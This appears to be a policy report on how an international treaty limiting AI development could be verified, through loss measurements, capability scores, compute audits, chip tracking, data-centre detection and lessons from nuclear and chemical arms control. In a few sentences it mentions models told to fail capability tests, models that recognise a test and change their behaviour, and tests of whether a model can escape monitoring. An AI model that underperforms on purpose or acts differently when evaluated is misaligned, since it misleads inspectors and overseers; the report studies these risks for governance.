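They would also have to choose the text. OpenAI's sample comes from its own codebase, which it would be very unlikely to share with a rival, let alone with China. The sample is also small, and Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. A developer that knew the text in advance could train its model to predict that text badly and so appear to comply. Inspectors could therefore write or collect new text for each check, as Ivanov did when he used only data from after the models' training.

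Even if the test text is fair, an inspector has to know that they are testing the right model. Loss describes the base model, as it was before reinforcement learning, and companies seldom release that version. A cheater could present an older or deliberately weakened one. To rule this out, the inspector would need training records that connect the base model to the finished one, such as the saved copies and hashes in Shavit's scheme.

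METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. That may satisfy the public in a country that trusts METR, but a rival government would probably want to see the evidence for itself.

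Companies sometimes disclose information they had withheld. According to Mowshowitz, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin strongly suspected that the unredacted report included Anthropic's loss figures. A month after METR's report came out, Anthropic published its loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Two governments might similarly agree to reveal loss figures in response to each other's disclosures.

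Models trained in secret are a harder problem. Inspectors can't measure the loss of a model they don't know exists, but a full list of chips would at least let them put an upper limit on the size of its training run. A treaty based on loss would therefore still need inspectors to count chips. They can also do this before a run starts, whereas they can't measure loss until a developer has trained something.

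### One measure or several

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other kinds of measurement: a score for the finished model, such as Epoch AI's index; tests of whether a model can escape monitoring; and figures on how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people remain involved. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, where they could test unreleased models.

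A score for the finished model fills the most obvious gap, since it reflects any capability added by reinforcement learning. Under the hypothetical limits in the table, a rule against exceeding either limit would stop o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, while the loss limit alone would stop only GPT-4.5.

But the index has problems too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a scale built from nearly 40 tests, and developers can train for them. The size of a point depends on how Epoch AI builds the scale, so a ten-point gain may mean something different at 130 than at 180. The score also varies with how long a model may reason and what tools it has. Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings but OpenAI's models with publicly available settings, so Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't come from a fair comparison.

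Kaplan argues that companies would find it harder to fake a low score than a high loss, because they would have to make their product worse or lie. The argument is good for companies that depend on customers, but a state with a secret military model has none to lose. It could show inspectors a weaker version or tell the model to fail the test. The most capable models may also recognize a test and change their behavior.

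Using several measures makes cheating harder only if they fail in different ways. Loss, test scores and figures on research speed all depend on access that the developer grants, so a state can defeat all three by hiding a model. Chip counts fail differently, because they miss improvements in method but don't require a developer to show its models to anyone. Each extra measure also gives negotiators another definition to argue about and inspectors another reason to look at secret work.

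This favors starting with chips in a treaty between rivals, and using the other measures on models that inspectors already know about. If a company's loss fell sharply or its scores jumped without a larger training run, inspectors would know the compute threshold had become too high. Companies that already give evaluators access could begin reporting such figures before any treaty exists.

The compute limit could also cover more than single runs. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that pacing should restrict AI research as a whole, because a company held to a fixed level of capability would keep accumulating better methods, and a rival that stole them could suddenly move ahead. He prefers to restrict research with a cap on compute. A cap on all the compute a company uses to develop AI would include the experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning that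 a limit on single runs can miss. Inspectors would then have to distinguish the chips used for development from those that serve customers, often in the same data center.

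## Whether large-scale training can be detected and checked

A cap on compute works only if inspectors can find a state's chips and tell what the chips are doing. Both tasks are easiest if the method for building advanced AI stays known and still takes tens of thousands of chips. Inspectors today could find most of the large data centers, but even in this case they could not reliably confirm what was running inside one.

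Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks, two for declared uses of compute and two for undeclared uses. For a declared use, inspectors must confirm that the chips did what their owner says and that this use was within the rules. To rule out undeclared uses, inspectors must account for all the chips in the data centers they know about and show that there are no other large data centers.

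A cheater needs to get past only one of these four checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation at three of the checks and a 30% chance at the fourth, their overall chance would be about 30%.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues reviewed the research, interviewed 18 experts, and identified six "layers" of verification. Each layer could in principle carry out all four checks on its own. How a layer works determines how much it depends on a known recipe.

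| Layer | What it does | Readiness | Does it need a known recipe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of what they run | Needs research, and perhaps new chips | Only to judge whether the recorded work is forbidden |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips send one another | Needs research | Only to judge whether the work is forbidden |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, for comparison with the declared work | Needs research | Yes, to convert power into computation |
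| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Could start soon | No |
| Interviews | Officials question staff | Could start soon | Very little |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Already exists | Partly, to know where to look |

The first layer relies on secure boot, a feature that stops a chip from running unapproved system software. The approved software could record each job and sign the record with a key that the chip's owner cannot read. Inspectors would still have to check a random sample of chips for tampering.

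A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program that both have read, on hardware that reveals only the result. An inspector could then test a model without being able to copy it, and the model's owner could not see the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions, but Baker and colleagues expect skilled hackers could break the current ones. A state may also distrust security features designed by a company in a rival country.

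Inspectors could add network taps and sensors to existing chips, which avoids some of these problems, although the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware around the chips. For the sensor layer, inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on a trusted cluster, much as in Shavit's scheme, and then compare the total declared work with the amount of computing estimated from power meter readings.

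The sensor layer depends most on knowing the training method. Suppose the meters imply 100 million chip-hours, and the owner has declared a familiar kind of training that should take about 60 million. The unexplained 40 million are too few for a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes 69 million. If the owner declares an unfamiliar method, inspectors may only be able to estimate that it should take between 30 and 100 million. The unexplained amount could then be between zero and 70 million, so inspectors could no longer rule out a forbidden run.

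The three layers that rely on people need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart rate human intelligence, in which they include whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible and usable in less than a year. If each of the three layers had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, and each failed independently of the others, the combined chance would be:

1 − (1 − 0.4)^3 ≈ 78%

The three layers would probably not fail independently, because a government that keeps its staff loyal or frightened weakens all of them at once. The true figure would therefore be lower. Baker and colleagues say the layers' effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and whether they keep quiet. The familiar method requires a large project with more people, which makes it easier to expose in this way too. But an engineer can also report a project that uses an unfamiliar method,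 if they realize it is forbidden.

### How long would the hardware take?

Harack and colleagues tried to reach conclusions that would hold even if conditions were bad for inspectors. They assumed developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that better methods may sharply raise what a given amount of compute can do. They also assumed that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work in detail.

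Their estimates for several kinds of agreement are approximate:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States would regulate data centers by installing special-purpose verification devices in them. The states would also build a data center that both sides had checked, where they could test models and records without revealing them.

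Harack and colleagues' plan handles unexpected AI methods better than the sensor layer does, because states would verify computations of any kind on AI chips. They argue that AI will always need hardware and that specialized chips will greatly outperform other kinds, so hardware controls should stay relevant even if AI changes fundamentally. This argument is reasonable for AI run at scale, but it is less reassuring if Byrnes is right that a few gaming chips could train a superintelligence, since a treaty could hardly put verification devices in every gaming computer.

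The five years also count only from when governments begin a serious effort. In 2026 IFP was still recommending that the United States build a fully verifiable data center, that two of its research agencies start verification programs, and that its intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's help.

The research field is small but growing. About 40 people attended the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties, which Cankaya described in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. At the *AViD Workshop 2026* in May, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them.

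A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A data center's owner might use one to prove that a declared computation produced a certain model, while keeping the model secret. In a 2026 update to a draft design, Cankaya wrote that such proofs were closer to practical use than he had thought. They could remove much of the need for a heavily guarded, isolated room for auditing secret data. He also saw promise in less intrusive ways of collecting evidence than network taps. These are one researcher's judgments, and nobody has yet tested the tools against a hostile government.

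Checks on inference may be ready before checks on training. A contributor to the discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term Low-Trust AI Compute* suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until training checks are ready. Under this plan, the checks that a treaty limiting training needs most would come last.

Governments might gain time by making training impossible in known data centers, which could be easier than checking it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes several technical restrictions, any one of which would probably block current training methods. The post's guess is that developers would need at least a year to invent methods that get around them, if they could do it at all. Installing the restrictions might also take about a year, so governments would have two years in total to build something sturdier.

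The restrictions depend more on a known training recipe than any other tool does, because they are designed around how training works now. The post excludes cases where AI is rapidly speeding up research. If AI doubled the speed of the search for a way around the restrictions, that search would take six months instead of a year.

### Auditing how a company divides its compute

Inspectors could also check what share of a company's compute goes to making AI more capable, without looking for any particular training run. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules on how companies allocate compute, first within the United States and later, if possible, internationally. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 17, 2026) explains how auditors could check whether companies follow such rules.

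Each company would log every hour of chip time it uses, including the user, the type of chip and the purpose. People and AI classifiers would then sort the work into categories. Capabilities work would cover anything that makes AI more capable, including experiments on algorithms, data preparation, training and the use of AI agents to help with research. It would also cover work that improves both safety and capabilities. The other categories would include serving customers, checking for misuse, research that does little for capabilities, and idle chips.

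The company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, weighted toward larger projects. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company under no limits uses 66% of its compute on capabilities, and a company that is slowing down uses 20%.

Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. The 6% figure is their own estimate, and no company has yet adopted the system.

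An audit with an error of that size would still show a cut from 66% to 20%, but it could easily miss a forbidden training run. If the error is a share of all a company's compute, a 6% error for OpenAI, which was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, is about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough to complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The audit therefore suits a treaty that slows research in general better than one that bans runs above a certain size.

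AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors rank jobs by compute and audit the largest to see whether they are capabilities research. A developer might try to split a large job into smaller ones, but Seferis and Fist concluded in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect this.

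The audit depends less on knowing how advanced AI will be built than a limit on single training runs does. It would count experiments with an unfamiliar kind of AI as capabilities work, as long as the classifiers recognized them. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work and that many edge cases exist. The audit would also miss a search that needed only ten H100s, because that amount of compute is within its margin of error.

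Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry real penalties. Companies would first include the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in their financial reports. Executives who were legally responsible for the figures would probably check them carefully. That pressure would be much weaker in an agreement between rival states, because a government running a secret program has little to fear from its own courts.

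### Finding data centers that nobody has declared

All these tools work only in data centers that inspectors can already access. For undeclared sites, inspectors would start with what they can see from outside.

The largest AI data centers are easy to spot, especially because of the equipment that cools their chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and cost $32 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that the sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of power after construction starts, so other governments should have at least a year's warning.

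Analysts can also estimate how much computing a site can do. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts find sites through news and satellite images, then work out the details from permits and company disclosures. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a September 2026 profile of a site in Nebraska, estimates 237 MW of power for computing equipment and chips equivalent to 199,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report that puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. So analysts can estimate the capacity of a site in China without the owner's help, at least when nobody is trying to hide it.

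Power alone is an uncertain guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 840 now. An inspector who measured the site's power but didn't know which chips were inside could misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of nearly three.

Satellite images can help check what companies say. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compared images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with public announcements and found inconsistencies. Thermal images can help show whether a site is running. SatVu, which sells thermal images, told DataCentreNews UK that it can take them by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 meters. Neither kind of image shows whether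 the chips are training a model or serving customers.

Satellites become much less useful for finding data centers as the sites get smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews the evidence on how large a site has to be for others to find it. The paper relies heavily on a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every site above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four smaller ones. The paper equates 10 MW with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The middle column of the table adds how much computation a site of each size could perform in 90 days, at 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each H100-equivalent.

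| H100-equivalents at one site | Possible training in 90 days | Detection if nobody tries to hide the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Mostly possible |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Mostly possible, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Much harder |
| 100 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Not feasible from images |

Koopmanschap and Barten think others cannot fully rule out that a state has hidden a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They point out that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis of public material, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

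Electricity records can narrow the search for large training sites but are rarely conclusive. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could plausibly visit all the sites above 10 MW, but not all those above 0.1 MW. Factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Foreign inspectors would also need the local power company's cooperation to get the records, whereas satellite images can be taken without it.

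Both methods find data centers whatever approach to AI their owners take, but inspectors need the recipe to know how small a site they have to find. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed treaties that ban training above a stated number of FLOP. Two set the limit at 10^27, one at 10^25, and MIRI's draft at 10^24. A site of 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days but would need about eight years for one of 10^27. A treaty with the higher limit could therefore rely mainly on satellites.

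Even the higher limits depend on the recipe staying as demanding as it is now. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year and that newer chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite. The time until a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 10 MW instead of 45 is then:

t = ln(45/10) / ln(3 × 1.6) ≈ 0.96 years

If the violator cannot get newer chips, this takes about 16 months instead. Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors probably can't prevent a given capability forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced AI, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

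### Chips with no known owner

Inspectors can look for chips as well as buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Analysts could trace 15.7 million of those to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million have Chinese owners and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

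The best public upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster is a million H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days. That is about 30 times as many chips as the same run would need over 90 days. Such a cluster probably doesn't exist, since the missing chips may well be scattered among thousands of ordinary buyers. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Analysts had located only 15% of the world's AI chips, although they had looked only for large sites.

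New chips are easier to follow. They pass through very few factories, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory they need. If states tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones hold up better because inspectors follow each chip individually, however few a violation requires.

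Tracking depends on a known way of building advanced AI only in that developers must still need the kinds of chips on the list. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming chips and ordinary processors out of their analysis.

### Training spread over many sites

A known training recipe suggests that developers will need a large building, because chips exchange data fastest when they are close together. In *Inside Prometheus*, Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) describe the gigawatt-scale cluster on which Meta built its Muse models. If many distant sites could train a model together, a large training run would no longer require a large building.

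The largest companies have already begun to spread their training across multiple clusters. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each trained on more than one. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect sites in different regions. This need not make inspection much harder, because each connected site is still very large, but inspectors would have to add up the compute at all of them instead of judging each one separately.

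Training over the ordinary internet would weaken the link far more, because the sites could be small. Internet connections are slow, so the sites have to exchange data less often or in smaller amounts, and the model learns somewhat less from the same computation. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites research in which dividing the work among eight groups of chips instead of one had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. Extending that trend to 10,000 groups suggests a run would need about six times as much compute for the same result.

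By compute, the largest completed run of this kind that its developers have described in detail is Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using computers that anyone on the internet could contribute. The 6ND rule gives:

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

They call it the largest such run in both compute and model size. Epoch AI's range for earlier runs reaches 6 × 10^23, so whether it used the most compute may depend on how one counts.

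A later run, Orion-100B, used a larger model. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, the developer's account, describes it as training at hundred-billion-parameter scale, and TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralized run ever announced. But it ran on only 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five American data centers. Even at full rated speed, those chips would need about a year to match the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

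Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest known frontier run. Most proposed treaties would allow it, though MIRI's draft would have required its developers to get approval. Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized runs like this one had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If that growth continued from Covenant-72B, decentralized runs would reach 10^26 FLOP around the end of 2027.

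Epoch AI thinks the techniques could work at that scale but doubts that volunteers and small companies will assemble enough chips to catch up with the frontier this decade. At its peak, the largest volunteer computing project so far, which simulated proteins, could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. A government would still have to obtain enough chips, though it would not need volunteers to supply them.

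Distributed training therefore does the most harm to methods for finding buildings. Whistleblowing, chip tracking and Shavit's random inspections do not require the chips to be in one place. To account for distributed training, Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors cover small data centers as well as large ones.

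## What arms control shows about fixed and changing technologies

Arms control offers five histories for testing the claim that a stable technology is easier to verify: uranium enrichment, nuclear tests, missiles, chemical weapons and biological weapons. Inspectors would lose track of AI training if better methods let it fit into ordinary buildings, and nuclear inspectors have already faced a similar problem with uranium enrichment.

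### Uranium enrichment

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and an enrichment plant raises that share. The wartime K-25 plant in the United States used gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas seeps through a membrane that the lighter isotope hits slightly more often. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp described K-25 as a single building that covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people and used three times as much electricity as Detroit. It could make enough uranium for 20 bombs a year.

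About 2,500 gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes, can now do the work of the K-25 plant. They fit in a space the size of a school gymnasium, about 1/77 of K-25's floor area, and use roughly as much power as an office building of that size, so satellite images show nothing unusual. Inspectors also have little to sample, because the machines run below atmospheric pressure and a leak draws air in instead of letting uranium out.

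Centrifuges also shorten breakout time. A diffusion plant holds so much gas that switching it from reactor fuel to bomb material takes about a year, whereas a centrifuge plant can switch in about a day. So inspectors need to watch a declared centrifuge plant much more closely than they would a diffusion plant like K-25.

Kemp's list of secret centrifuge programs shows how easily states hid them. US intelligence did not officially conclude that the Soviet Union had centrifuges until 34 years after the first Soviet plant. North Korea's program stayed hidden for 26 years, China's for about 21 and Libya's for 16. Countries took only about two years on average to develop a centrifuge good enough for a bomb. The slowest project, in Australia, took about six years and never employed more than six people.

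Kemp can list only the programs that somebody eventually discovered, so the full record may be worse. Sensors also contributed little to the discoveries. American agencies found Iran's program after about six years because they were already watching people involved in it and in Pakistan's program. North Korea revealed its own program during diplomatic talks.

Analysts who know one method well can miss a switch to another. Some American analysts suspected that the Soviet Union had started enriching uranium with centrifuges, but most assumed it still used gaseous diffusion because the United States did, and they kept looking for that. AI inspectors could make the same mistake if they expect every dangerous model to come from a giant pretraining run.

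As plants became easier to hide, inspectors needed more access. The IAEA used to check mainly the sites and material that states declared to it. After inspectors discovered how much Iraq had concealed, the agency's members agreed in 1997 on an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and ask for more information. Many states have accepted it, but Iran and North Korea, the two that have worried inspectors most, do not apply it.

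Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concluded that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that most of the countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, did not go on to build a bomb. He thinks they valued their economic and security ties more, and he would focus less on controlling technology and more on reducing states' reasons for wanting weapons. His evidence shows that a state may choose not to build a weapon even when it could do so in secret. Inspection may still have mattered, because part of what held these states back may have been the risk of being caught and losing those ties.

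### Nuclear tests and the argument over three or seven inspections

Seismology gives the best example of verification improving with time. In 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the experts concluded that 170 control posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons.

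Earthquakes also shake the ground, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In the early 1960s, its officials usually asked for 20 visits a year. They reasoned that inspectors should visit about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies roughly 100 such tremors a year.

The table shows what different quotas would have achieved if inspectors chose at random among 100 unidentified events and always recognized a test when they visited one.

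| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site of a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 90% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% |

Real inspectors would have done better than the table shows, because they would have gone to the most suspicious sites. Seven visits are plainly better than three for detecting a series of tests, but both are poor for detecting a single one. Seismologists could not settle the right quota, because it depends on how many secret tests a government thinks it can tolerate.

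The two sides came close on the number of inspections. Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that the United States had come down from 12 to 20 inspections to eight to ten. By early 1963 Washington was asking for seven, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev offered two or three, partly because of a misunderstanding. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets thought he had offered two to four, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

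In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that advances in seismology made the American insistence on inspection look unwarranted. The US government had also relied on data that exaggerated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes.

Khrushchev's main objection to inspections was that inspectors, as he wrote in his memoirs, "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Better data would not have removed that objection. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that on July 15, 1963, he withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. He still wanted a treaty, and the American envoy Averell Harriman suspected that he hoped to use one to isolate China. Three weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the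 others' territory. The ban did not cover underground tests, which then became routine.

Seismologists kept improving their methods anyway. An explosion mainly produces waves that squeeze the rock, while an earthquake is better at producing waves that shear it, and sensors closer to an event can tell the two apart even when it is small. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives a formula for the strength of the signal from an explosion in hard rock at China's Lop Nur test site:

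magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y

Y is the explosion's energy in kilotons. The constants vary from place to place, but they don't depend on who designed the bomb or when. A one-kiloton explosion at Lop Nur has a magnitude of 4.45 with any bomb design. Every improvement in seismometers, computing and maps of the Earth's interior therefore helps the inspector.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, would ban all nuclear tests. By 2012, the National Research Council put the detection threshold at about 200 tons worldwide and 20 tons for places of interest with sensors within 1,600 kilometers. The CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organization, says its network can detect tests of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and detected all six that North Korea has declared. The network's design calls for 170 seismic stations, which happens to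 be the number of posts the Geneva experts proposed, but its threshold for underground tests is about a tenth of theirs.

Even so, small tests still cause disputes. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test on June 22, 2020. An American official put the magnitude at 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. For very small explosions the National Research Council replaces the 0.75 in the formula with 1, which gives:

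Y = 10^(2.75 − 4.45) ≈ 0.02 kilotons, or 20 tons

The explosion could have been larger if China muffled it in a big underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The CTBTO recorded two tiny events 12 seconds apart that day, but they were far too small for it to identify the cause. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in October 2026 to learn how to spot decoupled tests. According to the National Research Council, the only two ways to disguise a test that deserve serious discussion are decoupling it and hiding it among mining explosions.

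The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspicious site, but only once it is in force, and nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it first have not done so. Detection of nuclear tests has improved for more than 60 years, but states have still not brought a full ban into force.

### SALT I and the missiles that carried more warheads

Soviet leaders' resistance to inspectors also shaped the first agreement to limit long-range missiles. Throughout arms talks from 1946 to 1970, the United States demanded some form of on-site inspection and the Soviet Union usually refused, according to a history from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites. The two sides therefore needed to limit something satellites could count. In the 1972 agreement, SALT I, they froze the number of missile launchers, meaning underground silos and the launch tubes on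 submarines. The United States could keep 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

The number of launchers is a good measure of a missile force as long as each missile carries one warhead. But engineers had already learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The United States deployed these multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) on land in 1970 and at sea in 1971, and the Soviet Union followed on land in 1975 and at sea in 1978, according to FAS.

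The yearly totals in Norris and Cochran's *US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* show how much the SALT I limit did not cover. They combine American land- and sea-based missiles and exclude bombers, which the agreement did not limit.

| End of year | US missile launchers | Warheads on them | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 1.1 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2.4 |
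| 1975 | 1,710 | 6,112 | 3.6 |
| 1978 | 1,710 | 7,264 | 4.2 |

Soviet missile warheads tripled from about 2,000 in 1972 to 6,000 in 1979, but a satellite analyst would have counted the same number of launchers each year and found no violation. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, part of the Pentagon's official history, concludes that the lack of any limit on MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target) made the arms race worse.

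A compute threshold has the same weakness, because better methods make each permitted run more powerful. AI would also outgrow its limit much sooner. The number of warheads per American launcher took eight years to rise 3.8-fold, whereas if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a fixed amount of compute would become 3.8 times as effective in about 15 months.

The United States had been deploying MIRVs for two years when it signed, so the negotiators did not fail because the technology surprised them. Verification was not the main obstacle either. Counting warheads would have required inspections that Moscow refused, so the negotiators settled on launchers, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains. But the two sides could have banned further flight tests instead. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Michael Krepon writes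 that the US government's own advisory committee thought such a ban could be monitored without inspectors on Soviet soil.

Krepon argues that hard-liners in Washington and Moscow wanted MIRVs and took care not to negotiate a ban. Henry Kissinger, who led the policy as national security advisor, gave several reasons for the lack of a ban in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*: MIRVs were the only funded program that could counter the Soviet buildup, American officials doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten theirs, and Moscow had ignored hints about a ban. The Wilson Center paper *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* adds that Nixon and Kissinger hoped to regain superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own MIRVs.

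The START treaty of 1991 partly repaired the limit by assigning a number of warheads to each type of missile and letting inspectors check some of the missiles. An AI treaty could similarly assign a capability to each amount of compute, based on the best training method known at the time. But a laboratory can test a better method on a few chips without anyone noticing, whereas American and Soviet engineers had to flight-test a missile before they could rely on it, and the other side could watch the test.

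### Chemical weapons and the limits of a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers new inventions better than SALT I did because it combines a list with a general ban. The list sorts known poisons and their ingredients into three schedules. Governments must declare the plants that handle significant amounts of these chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit. The general ban, known as the general-purpose criterion, covers any toxic chemical that a state makes or keeps for use as a weapon, even if it is not on the list. Chlorine, for example, is not on the schedules because industry uses so much of it, but a state that fills bombs with it still breaks the treaty.

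A list also makes inspections less intrusive. Inspectors can set their equipment to report only chemicals connected with the treaty, so a company's other products stay secret. If inspectors of AI development knew exactly what a forbidden training run looked like, they could similarly use software that reports only such runs. But equipment programmed to recognize known poisons may not report a new one.

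Soviet chemists had been developing new nerve agents, called Novichok agents, since the 1970s. Some are deadlier than the nerve agents on the treaty's original list. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the program, revealed it in the early 1990s, before the treaty took effect. States still left the agents off the list, and Western diplomats seem to have avoided the subject partly for fear of spreading the recipes. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, which did not include any Novichok. Just over five months later, someone used a Novichok to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

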